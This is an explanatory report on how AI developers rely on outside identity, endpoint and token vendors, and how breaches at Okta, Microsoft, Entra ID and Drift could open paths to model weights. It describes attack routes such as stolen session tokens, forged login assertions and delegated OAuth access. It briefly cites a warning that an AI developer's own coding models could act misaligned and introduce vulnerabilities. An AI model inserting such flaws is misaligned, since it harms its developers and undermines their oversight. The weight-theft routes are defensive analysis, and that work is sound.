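# How AI developers depend on outside identity and security vendors, and what that means for model weights

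## What AI developers buy from security vendors

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, buy much of their computer security from other firms. One vendor runs the login page for employees. Another supplies software that monitors laptops and servers for intruders. Others sell the physical keys that employees log in with, or issue the certificates that machines use to verify each other's identity. Most large companies buy the same products, often from the same few vendors, but AI developers use them to protect model weights, which are files that cost a great deal to produce and that a thief could use with little further work.

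Each purchase also gives the vendor some control over the customer's systems. An attacker who breaks into the vendor may be able to use that control to reach the customer, even if the customer's own defences never failed. How far such an attack could go depends on where the model weights are stored, who can open them, and which outside companies can affect that access.

### Model weights and where the copies sit

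The files hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* quotes OpenAI's description of them as sequences of numbers in a file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, focuses on them because they condense everything a developer has spent on data, computing and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. RAND reasons that the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to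 infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy, limit its use or take it back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Copies of a model's weights exist in several places. During training, the chips in a cluster hold the current weights in memory, and the training job regularly saves snapshots to storage so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. The developer also stores the finished model and copies it to inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions, usually in several data centres. Frontier models run to terabytes, which in RAND's view makes bulk copying easier to notice. But a developer cannot simply take the models offline, because customers expect to reach them at any hour.

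Programs such as training jobs, inference servers and evaluation runs read the weights far more often than people do. Researchers and engineers need to launch those programs, and a smaller number of administrators maintain the storage, cluster and cloud accounts they run on. As RAND points out, most of this work does not require anyone to read out the whole file, so a developer can offer an interface that lets people use a model without copying it.

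Being able to use a model is different from being able to copy it, as an incident at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and for roughly two weeks they could also access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took the weights, which are kept in storage that an API key does not give access to.

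OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 policy document, lists encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. But a storage service ordinarily decrypts the file for any request that carries valid authorisation, so an attacker who can log in as the right person, or take over a server that already has access, gets readable weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from May 2024, describes future hardware that would keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic, as an extra layer of protection in case an attacker controls the host machine or the storage. Without such hardware, the security of the weights depends heavily on stopping attackers from passing as an authorised person or program, and outside vendors help make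 that check many times a day.

### From the laptop to the training job

Take a researcher at a developer with a fairly ordinary arrangement; real companies differ in the details.

The researcher unlocks a laptop with a PIN or a fingerprint, which the machine checks locally. An endpoint agent is already running. This security software has high privilege, meaning it can inspect or stop almost anything else on the machine, and it takes instructions from its vendor's cloud. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft sell such agents. When the agent installs an update, the operating system checks a code-signing certificate, which confirms which company issued the program but not that the program is harmless.

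The laptop then joins the company network by presenting its own certificate. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named website, machine or company. Many companies run a private authority for their own machines and rely on public ones, such as DigiCert or Let's Encrypt, for websites. The researcher's browser accepts the login page as genuine because a public authority signed its certificate.

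That page belongs to the identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and tells other systems to let that user in. Okta and Microsoft Entra ID are two of the best known. The researcher enters a name and then touches or reads a hardware token, a physical device that proves the user's identity. Older tokens display a code that changes every minute or so. The token generates the code from a secret number, and the login server needs the same number to check it, so a second copy of the secret always exists. Newer tokens hold a passkey, a private key that stays inside the device and signs a fresh challenge at each login. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, explains that nobody can copy such a key remotely and that the login fails on a fraudulent page because the token responds only to the real site.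 A developer that uses passkeys no longer relies on the token's maker to guard a secret, but still relies on it to build the device properly.

The identity provider then issues a short statement of which employee has logged in and signs it with a signing key, a secret key whose signature other systems accept as proof. Every application that accepts the signature opens without another password, an arrangement called single sign-on. These applications check only the signature, not the hardware token. The browser keeps a session token, a piece of data that proves the login has happened, and anyone who copies it can act as the researcher until it expires. If the researcher also lets a scheduling tool or coding assistant work in other applications on their behalf, that tool receives delegated access, a standing permission that can last for months.

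In the afternoon the researcher submits a training job that starts from an existing model. Reading the stored weights may require a second person's approval (two-party authorisation). That person probably logged in through the same identity provider as the researcher, so an attacker who can forge one login may be able to forge both. A scheduler then starts the job across many servers, under a machine account whose credentials typically come from the cloud provider. The servers may also run an endpoint agent.

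### Three ways a vendor can fail its customer

Some vendors hold their customers' secrets. A maker of devices that display login codes may keep the secret numbers used to generate those codes, and a software company may store its customers' session tokens and delegated permissions. A thief who copies these secrets can use them later without breaking into the vendor again. The customer can recover by replacing every stolen secret, provided somebody notices the theft and knows what the thief took.

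Other vendors can run code on the customer's machines. An attacker who controls an endpoint agent's cloud console or update channel does not need a password, because the agent already runs on the laptop or server with more privileges than the employee who uses the machine. Resetting passwords does not help while the attacker still controls the agent.

A vendor's failure can also let an attacker log in as an employee. If an identity provider's signing key leaks, or its support desk resets an employee's login for an impostor, every connected application will admit the attacker. The customer will find this hard to spot because its own systems are working as designed and the logs show an ordinary employee login.

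| Vendor | Customer secrets it may hold | Where it can run code | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Password records, live sessions | Small connector programs, if the customer installs them | That a login belongs to a named employee |
| Endpoint agent vendor | Whatever the agent uploads, which can include credentials | Every machine with the agent | That a device is in good order |
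| Hardware token maker | Secret numbers for code-showing tokens; none for passkeys made on the device | Inside the token only | That a token is a genuine model |
| Certificate authority | Usually none | Nowhere | That a public key belongs to a named site, machine or company |

An attacker who gains one of these powers can also use it to gain another. Code on a laptop can read the session tokens in the browser, so an attacker who controls the endpoint agent can impersonate the user. An attacker who forges an administrator's login may be able to open the console that controls the agents.

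### Who uses which vendor

Outsiders know little about which vendors hold these powers at which developer. The fullest account by a developer is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which described the company's research supercomputers as of 5 June 2024. OpenAI ran them on Microsoft's Azure cloud and built its identity system on Microsoft's Entra ID, including the checks that flag unusual logins. It used Kubernetes, an open-source program, to assign jobs to servers, and added gVisor, an isolation layer developed at Google, for some riskier tasks.

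OpenAI built its own service, AccessManager, to send each access request to the appropriate approvers. Access to storage holding model weights required approval from several people, and grants to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Reaching the weights still required authenticating through Azure, so in mid-2024 a single outside company, Microsoft, supplied both the login and the storage. OpenAI identified other products and services only by category, listing a "modern VPN", key management services and an outside consultancy that tested its defences. It deliberately withheld the details of its detection tools.

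This is good evidence for 2024 but weaker evidence for today. OpenAI (2025) still pointed readers to the same architecture in a February update on its voluntary commitments. In the summer of 2026, an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face led OpenAI to halt some research workloads and rebuild parts of the environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened isolation for programs that run untrusted code. It had also redesigned its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold all the time whether or not they need them. These changes should reduce what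 a stolen login can reach. OpenAI did not mention Entra ID or any other identity provider in that document, so it is only a reasonable guess that its research logins still rely on Microsoft.

An AI developer's compliance documents can leave out some of its security vendors. OpenAI says in its governance framework that its security programme follows ISO 27001 and related standards and undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests over several months whether a company's controls work. Developers share the resulting reports with business customers through websites called trust portals, which often also list subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data. A vendor that only logs in employees handles staff data, so it need not appear on that list.

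OpenAI is more specific about what it requires of its suppliers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* requires them to use single sign-on for the systems that support their work for OpenAI, with the identity provider enforcing multi-factor login. Suppliers must also cancel a departing worker's credentials within one business day and review access at least quarterly. These rules are sensible, but they also make each supplier's identity provider a fourth party to OpenAI (a supplier's supplier), which OpenAI probably did not choose.

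Most of the remaining names come from vendors' advertising. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey hardware token, writes that OpenAI uses its keys internally to protect employees and infrastructure from phishing. This claim is more credible than most because it appeared in an announcement of custom keys for ChatGPT users, a joint project with OpenAI, which could have objected. Yubico does not say whether every employee carries a key or which systems require one. The FIDO Alliance repeats the claim without adding evidence.

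Other vendor claims seem to concern customer logins rather than staff logins. Ory's *Fortifying the Front Line* names OpenAI as a customer but describes the software as protecting OpenAI's user base, not its staff. Daring Fireball's *WorkOS* (2025), a technology blog's thank-you note to a paying sponsor, lists OpenAI among the more than 1,000 customers of WorkOS, a login broker that has had a security incident of its own. The note doesn't specify what OpenAI uses WorkOS for, but the product it advertises helps software companies sell to business customers. A breach at either firm could matter a good deal to OpenAI's users, but nothing in these claims connects either firm to the storage that holds model weights.

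Cisco (2026) advertises that OpenAI runs on Cisco. The product is Cilium, open-source software that connects the programs inside a Kubernetes cluster and controls which of them may exchange data. If the claim is true, Cilium is in a sensitive position in OpenAI's systems. But Cisco adds that the managed Kubernetes services of every major cloud company are built on the same open-source foundation. A developer can therefore run Cilium without a contract with Cisco, or get it as part of a cloud service without choosing it.

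Outsiders know more about Anthropic's security controls and incidents than about which vendors' products it uses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, mentions that Anthropic's published controls include letting only approved programs run and capping the flow of data out of its network. The essay puts leading developers in general at about the third of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October. Its risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors warn investors about kinds of harm, so they are unlikely to list the login products a company uses. One warning that Nolan quotes is still relevant to suppliers. Anthropic's own models write a large and growing share of its code, and the company cautions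 that misaligned behaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". A model in that role has some of the power of a vendor that can run code on its customer's machines, but no outside company is accountable for it.

Google buys far less of this from outside vendors. It runs its own cloud and its own identity system, which it also sells to other companies. Its engineers wrote the firmware for its Titan login keys, although other firms manufacture the hardware, and its subsidiary Google Trust Services is a public certificate authority. Google itself could provide most of the systems between a Google DeepMind researcher's laptop and a training job that another developer would get from vendors. This gives an attacker fewer outside companies to break into, but it also puts identity, keys, certificates and storage under one company's control. An intruder who gets deep enough into Google's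 shared systems may not have to defeat a second company's defences to reach the weights.

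## Identity providers for employee logins

Companies like single sign-on because they can enforce strict login rules in one place and shut out a departing worker with a single change. But an attacker who steals the right token or key, or finds the right flaw, can open the connected applications without anyone's password.

### How single sign-on works

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer opens the company's code repository in a browser.

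1. The repository finds no current login, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the engineer's password or passkey, and perhaps also whether the company manages the laptop. Anyone who controls the provider can skip this check, or can register a login device of their own on the engineer's account.
3. The provider writes an assertion, a short message with the engineer's name, the application it is meant for and an expiry time, and signs it with its signing key. Under the older standard, SAML, the assertion is an XML document. Under the newer one, OpenID Connect, it is a compact token. Anyone who has a copy of the key can write an equally valid assertion for any employee.
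4. The browser carries the assertion to the repository, which checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and then opens the engineer's account. It usually does not ask the provider whether the login really took place.
5. The repository gives the browser a session token and accepts that token from then on. The provider has also started a session of its own, so the next application opens without another login. A thief who copies the repository's token gets into the repository. A thief who copies the provider's token may get into everything the engineer can use.

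Multi-factor authentication protects only the login step. An attacker who steals a session token can use the engineer's existing session, and one who has the provider's signing key can forge proof of a login. A provider can limit the damage by asking for the second factor again before sensitive actions, but many companies keep these requests rare because employees find them tiresome.

Each customer of an identity provider has a tenant, its own separate area of the service. The tenant's administrators can create accounts, reset logins and decide which outside identity providers to accept. An attacker with an administrator's session does not need the signing key, because the provider will issue genuine assertions for any account the attacker creates or takes over.

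### Stolen sessions at Okta

When a customer has trouble with its login pages, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The recording can include live session tokens unless the customer removes them first. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to these files in Okta's support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the company's own account by its chief security officer, reports that the intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and used tokens from them to hijack the sessions of five of those customers. The breach did not affect Okta's production login service, according to Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach* (2023).

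The intruder got in through a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely broke into the employee's Google account or a personal device. If so, a break-in to one person's private account or device led to administrator sessions at several security companies.

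1Password, which makes a password manager, was the first to warn Okta, on 29 September. Its internal *Security Incident report* (2023) describes how the intruder used an IT worker's session to enter the company's Okta administration pages. The intruder changed and activated a connection to a second identity provider, run through Google, and then requested a list of administrators. That request triggered an automatic email to the IT worker, who had not requested the list and alerted the security team. Other actions, such as viewing groups, had left no log entries. 1Password removed the Google connection over the weekend, and the intruder's attempt to use it on 2 October failed. The company found no sign that the intruder had reached any system outside Okta.

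The intruder went directly to a list of files in Okta's support system. This recorded a different kind of event from the one Okta's investigators were searching for, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. 1Password also leaned towards malware, partly because Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened the HAR file before the attack.

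BeyondTrust, which sells security software for privileged accounts, raised the alarm on 2 October. An administrator there had uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes an intruder was using the session token from it. BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open the Okta administration console, so the intruder was blocked there (BeyondTrust, 2023). But Okta's programming interface accepted the same token without applying that rule, and the intruder used it to create an account disguised as a backup service. BeyondTrust staff detected the account through their monitoring and disabled it before anyone could use it. The administrator had logged in with FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, but the intruder did not have to defeat it because the token came from a session that was already logged in.

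BeyondTrust asked Okta on 3 October to bring in its security team and repeated its concerns on calls on 11 and 13 October. Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company initially believed the alert was not caused by a breach of its own systems. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta searched its logs for that address, found the service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day.

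On 17 October Okta also cancelled the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken. But its logs were missing the last few hours of the intrusion, and it did not cancel the tokens from those hours until 19 October. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, was attacked on 18 October, probably through one of the tokens Okta had missed. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder took over two employee accounts in Cloudflare's Okta tenant. Cloudflare's security team spotted the activity, contacted Okta before Okta had notified it, and cut off the access before the intruder could reach the production network, which has its own access checks.

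Cloudflare disclosed in February 2024 that it had failed to replace a few credentials stolen in the same breach, and that an intruder had used them in November 2023 to read its internal wiki and some source code.

Four of the five hijacked customers noticed the attack before Okta told them. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare both credit products they sell, so their accounts are partly advertising, but Okta's timeline supports the order of events. All three named companies work in security and watch their login systems more closely than most firms do, so an ordinary company might have missed the email about a list of administrators, or the extra service account.

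In November 2023, Okta revised its account to say that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except customers in some separate government environments. Paganini (2023) explains in *Okta reveals additional attackers' activities in October 2023 Breach* that the report contained no passwords, but many of the people on it administered their company's Okta tenant. Attackers could use the report to contact administrators and try to trick them into giving up their logins.

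If an AI developer used Okta, an attacker with a stolen administrator session could have created an account or taken over an existing one, then entered any application the company had connected to Okta. Those applications might have given access to source code, internal documents and chat. The attacker could have reached the model weights only if the cloud account that stores them also accepted Okta logins. Even then, the attacker would have had to get past any separate approval rules and copy a very large file before anyone noticed the unusual administrator activity. The three companies that published reports of what happened to them noticed such activity quickly.

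Okta has since made stolen sessions harder to use. In 2023 it blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops and added an option that forces administrators to log in again if their network changes. A later Okta white paper lists device-bound single sign-on for Windows and Mac among the features launched since May 2026. Such features tie a session to one machine, so a token copied from a HAR file should be useless elsewhere. They protect less against an attacker who already controls the employee's laptop.

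### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that several investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation.

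The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active. A consumer key should not have opened business mailboxes, but Microsoft had begun publishing the public halves of its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that told them apart. As a result, Exchange Online, its business email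 service, accepted logins signed with the consumer key, and the group could access essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 and 16 June 2023, its security staff saw alerts from a rule they had written to catch unusual mailbox access. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few other victims had bought. When the Commerce Department asked for its earlier records, Microsoft could not provide full logs because it had not collected them for customers on cheaper licences. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen credentials or compromised devices in the usual way. It did not realise until 26 June that the attackers were signing valid tokens with one of its keys.

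When the Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The company had examined 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects, without direct evidence, a link to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group compromised the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, then used the engineer's login token inside Microsoft's network. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

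The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other large cloud companies already used protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009. It now records as many login tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so it can reject one it never issued even if the signature is valid. The Board also recommended replacing keys automatically and often, keeping them in isolated hardware, and giving each customer a separate key so that one stolen key could not expose every customer.

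The Board notes that the database check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. Google can look up a token presented to Gmail because it runs both Gmail and the identity provider, but another company's code repository can only check the token's signature. Most AI developers use many outside applications, so they would remain exposed to forged assertions there even if their identity provider followed the Board's advice.

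Storm-0558 stole email. The same access at an AI developer would have exposed unpublished research, security plans and perhaps passwords sent between colleagues, but not the storage that holds the weights. The Board found that the key would also have worked on other applications, both Microsoft's and outside ones, that accepted consumer accounts or failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft is confident that the group used it only on Exchange Online.

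A stolen business signing key would be far more dangerous, because its holder could both request access to the weights and approve the request under colleagues' names, leaving an approval record that looked complete.

Microsoft addressed the specific failures in June and July 2023 by cancelling the stolen key, fixing the software that had confused consumer and business keys, replacing its other signing keys and improving its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The Board as a whole was less reassured and pointed to a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence had reached the email of Microsoft's own staff and some of its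 source code.

### When the customer's own key is stolen

Some companies run their own identity server, or keep an old one connected to a cloud service. These companies hold their own signing keys, and an intruder who copies a company's key can forge SAML assertions for any of its employees, a technique called Golden SAML. The intruder can do this on any computer, so the identity server has no record of the logins. In 2020, Russian intelligence used forged assertions against some of the organisations it had entered through tampered software from SolarWinds, a maker of network management tools.

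To stop this attack, the company has to realise that the signing key has been stolen, replace it, and make sure that every application stops accepting the old one. Resetting passwords is not enough. A forged login appears as a successful login in the application's logs but has no matching entry in the identity server's logs. A company can detect the forgery by comparing the two, though this is tedious across dozens of applications.

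An AI developer that runs its own identity server depends somewhat less on a vendor, but it has to protect its signing key from the same state hackers who obtained Microsoft's. If that key were stolen, only one company would be threatened, whereas the theft of Microsoft's consumer key threatened thousands. That may be little comfort to the developer, since an attacker who wants its weights doesn't need access to the other companies.

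An attacker can sometimes get a similar result without stealing a key. Many companies accept logins from a second identity provider, such as a partner's or a newly acquired subsidiary's. Okta's blog *Threat Intelligence* (2026) warns that a malicious administrator at the second provider could issue a correctly signed assertion in the name of a privileged user. If the company links accounts automatically by name, the attacker is then logged in as that user. Okta advises customers to turn off automatic linking for administrators. The intruder at 1Password was probably preparing a similar attack by activating the Google connection, since 1Password recognised the pattern from earlier attacks on Okta customers.

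### A flaw across all Entra ID tenants

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that he could impersonate anyone in almost any organisation that used Microsoft's Entra ID, without stealing anything. His account, *One Token to rule them all* (2025), describes two weaknesses that made this possible.

One weakness was a type of credential that Microsoft had never documented, called an Actor token. Microsoft's own services use these tokens when they act for a user. For example, when Exchange fetches something from another Microsoft service, it attaches an unsigned statement of which user it is acting for, and the receiving service accepts it. An Actor token works for 24 hours, and nobody can cancel it during that time. The other weakness was that Azure AD Graph, an old programming interface for managing Entra ID, did not properly check which tenant an Actor token came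 from. Mollema could therefore use a token from his own test tenant to pose as any user in another company's tenant, including a Global Administrator, who has full control of it.

Entra ID lets a company set rules about which devices and locations users may log in from, but Actor tokens bypassed those rules, so even a carefully run tenant was exposed. Mollema also worked out that an attacker could have moved quickly from company to company through guest accounts, which businesses routinely give to outside consultants and partners. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants. Government clouds with separate signing keys were probably safe from an attack that started in the public cloud, which supports the Board's advice to limit what any one key gives access to.

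The victim's logs would have shown little evidence of an attack. Requesting an Actor token left no record, and any record would have been in the attacker's tenant. Reading the victim's directory left no record either, although it could reveal users, security rules, application permissions and some recovery keys for encrypted laptops. Changes to the tenant usually created an audit entry, but the entry showed a real administrator's username, so it would have looked like routine work. Mollema and two colleagues noticed a mismatch in these entries, which had the administrator's username but the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search that finds such entries, but it cannot detect an attacker who only read data.

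Microsoft searched its internal records and detected no abuse. This is the best evidence available, and it makes a large campaign unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a single careful attacker, because the tokens left few traces and customers cannot repeat Microsoft's search.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. On 6 August, Microsoft also blocked applications from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface if they used credentials that customers can add. This largely confined such tokens to Microsoft's own internal services. Microsoft had written that July about removing insecure old practices like this one, but Mollema notes that it did not disclose how many of its services still used the tokens.

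Customers heard about the flaw on 4 September, when Microsoft published an entry for it, CVE-2025-55241, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Board had asked cloud companies to publish such entries even when customers have nothing to install, and Microsoft did so. But the notice was very short. The technology news site The Stack called it bare-bones, and SecurityWeek argued that its assurance that customers didn't need to act disguised a far greater threat. A security team reading it would have had little reason to go back through its logs until Mollema published the details on 17 September.

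This flaw was more dangerous than the other two cases for an AI developer that keeps its weights on Azure, because a Global Administrator can take control of the company's Azure subscriptions, the accounts that hold its servers and storage. If OpenAI's research systems still ran on Entra ID and Azure in July 2025, an attacker who knew of the flaw could have started as a Global Administrator, without tricking an employee or breaking into a laptop.

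OpenAI's rule that several people must approve access to weights might not have helped much, because an administrator of the whole tenant may be able to grant access without those approvals. Other defences could still have worked, since the attacker would have had to change settings, which leaves audit entries, and then get the files past the network's limits on outgoing traffic. An attacker with enough control of the Azure account could perhaps have changed those limits too, or copied the files straight from storage, depending on how OpenAI had divided its administrators' powers. There is no public evidence that anyone tried.

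### Attacks in 2026

Entra ID had another critical flaw in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that the flaw received the highest possible severity score and could let an outsider run code remotely. It also reports that Microsoft acknowledged attackers had used the flaw, and said it had fully dealt with the problem and customers did not need to act. Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, describes the attacks only as reported.

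Running code inside an identity provider could be worse than anything Storm-0558 did if the code ran near the signing keys, or fairly harmless if it ran in an isolated part of the service. A customer cannot tell from its own logs where the code ran and has to rely on Microsoft's investigation, much as the victims did in 2023.

Three months later, attackers exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors the link between a company's own user directory and Entra ID. They read administrators' email addresses and metadata about customers' tenants. *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers on 19 November. This information would not let anyone log in. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) points out that it is mainly useful for phishing, the same risk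 that followed the theft of Okta's contact list in 2023.

Criminals have become good at using such lists. In January 2026, a group calling itself ShinyHunters claimed a series of break-ins at companies that used single sign-on from Okta, Microsoft and Google. According to UpGuard's *Okta Suffers Alleged Breach According to Dark Web Reports* (2026), the group allegedly telephoned employees and guided them through a fake login page that captured the second factor as they entered it. Okta responded that its own platform remained secure, which may well be true, since the callers needed only an employee's cooperation.

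According to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026), in November Okta linked a voice-phishing group that is still active, and was previously associated with ShinyHunters, to a new site for leaking stolen data, although nobody has confirmed who runs the site. Passkeys defeat fake login pages, but a caller can still try to persuade a help desk to reset an employee's login. Attackers did this to Okta administrator accounts before the 2023 hacks of the casino companies Caesars and MGM.

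AI has made it easier to search for weak spots. In October and early November 2026, Okta saw automated probing of several hundred tenants of its own service and of Auth0, its product for customer logins. It believes that several groups were using AI agents, probably with ARTEX, an autonomous penetration-testing framework. The agents registered thousands of fake accounts, tried leaked passwords and checked whether applications properly verified the signatures on login tokens. They were looking for mistakes that customers had made in their own settings, and they adjusted their approach to each tenant as they learned more about it. Okta saw no new techniques and no exploitation of flaws in any identity platform.

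One of the groups, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state, got into some customers' Entra tenants that autumn by another route. ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms, ran a cloud backup product with standing permission to connect to its customers' tenants. The group obtained the secret behind that permission and used it to enter Microsoft 365 environments. It did not need to break Entra ID or fool an employee, because the customers had already given the backup product access. On 17 October, ConnectWise disabled seven of its integrations with Microsoft.

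## Login brokers and connected applications

The companies that Storm-0940 entered through ConnectWise had probably never thought of a backup product as part of their login system. An AI developer may connect dozens of such applications to its email, chat, code and customer records. Some of them accept a login that also works elsewhere, and others hold delegated access to a much more important system. They tend to get a lighter security review than an identity provider because most of them look unimportant, and nobody keeps model weights in a help forum or a sales chatbot.

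Login brokers, which pass logins between a software product and its customers' identity providers, are just as easy to overlook. The product relies on the broker to confirm who a customer's employees are, but those employees rarely notice the broker.

### How a minor application gets major access

Suppose a sales manager wants the chatbot on the company's website to record each enquiry in Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep their customer records. The manager clicks "connect" in the chatbot's settings. Salesforce asks the manager to log in and approve a list of the permissions the chatbot would have. It then issues a token to the chatbot's maker under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access. The chatbot sends this token with every later request, and Salesforce lets it do whatever the manager approved.

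Using a token is safer than the older practice of giving an application the user's password, because the company can limit the chatbot to certain actions and cancel the token without affecting the manager's own login.

In practice, companies lose part of that benefit. Many applications request broad permissions, sometimes because the service they connect to offers only a few coarse choices. The token may expire within hours, but the application often holds a second one, called a refresh token, which it can exchange for new tokens for months without involving the manager. The manager used a passkey only once, when approving the chatbot, and may since have forgotten about it or left the company.

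The chatbot's maker also has to store all its customers' tokens. An attacker who breaks into that storage can bypass hundreds of separate login systems, and the customers' security teams cannot see the break-in because it happens on another company's servers.

Access can also spread further than anyone approved. If an engineer once pasted a cloud password into a support case stored in Salesforce, anyone with the chatbot's token may be able to read and use it, even though the permission the manager approved listed only customer records.

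### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens held by Drift, an AI chatbot and marketing tool from Salesloft. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications that customers had connected to Drift. Okta's later post *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700.

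The victims included several security companies, such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Their own products could do little to help. Drift and Salesforce are both cloud services, so the thieves could take the data from Salesforce without touching the victims' networks or laptops.

Most of the stolen material was sales and support records, but Google's investigators found that the thieves searched it for passwords and cloud access keys, which is more worrying for an AI developer. A key in an old support case might open an unused test server or storage that holds something valuable, depending on the permissions its owner gave it and whether anyone has replaced it since.

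Okta was also a Drift customer. Its logs showed that someone had tried to access its Salesforce records with a stolen Drift token, and the attempts matched the attack indicators Google had published. The token was valid, but Okta had set Salesforce to accept requests only from approved internet addresses, so Salesforce rejected these requests from other addresses.

The restriction was possible only because Drift had published the range of addresses its servers used and Salesforce lets customers restrict a connected application to such a range. To apply a similar rule to people, Okta also had to send its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses. Okta concedes that many software vendors do not offer this kind of restriction, so Okta cannot use it everywhere.

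Attackers used the same approach again from late October 2025, stealing tokens from Gainsight, another product that companies connect to Salesforce. Okta suggests that they had access to tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and again reported no breach. Both of its posts promote its products and an industry standard it backs, but the lack of a reported breach at Okta after attacks on two suppliers is fairly good evidence that the restriction works.

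An address rule stops a thief who copies a token and uses it from another computer. It would not have stopped an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's servers, because those requests would have come from an approved address. Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that received it by making the program sign every request with a private key. A copied token is then useless without the key, but an attacker who controls the program can use both. Both controls force the attacker to stay in the vendor's systems for as long as the theft lasts, which gives the vendor more chances to notice the intrusion.

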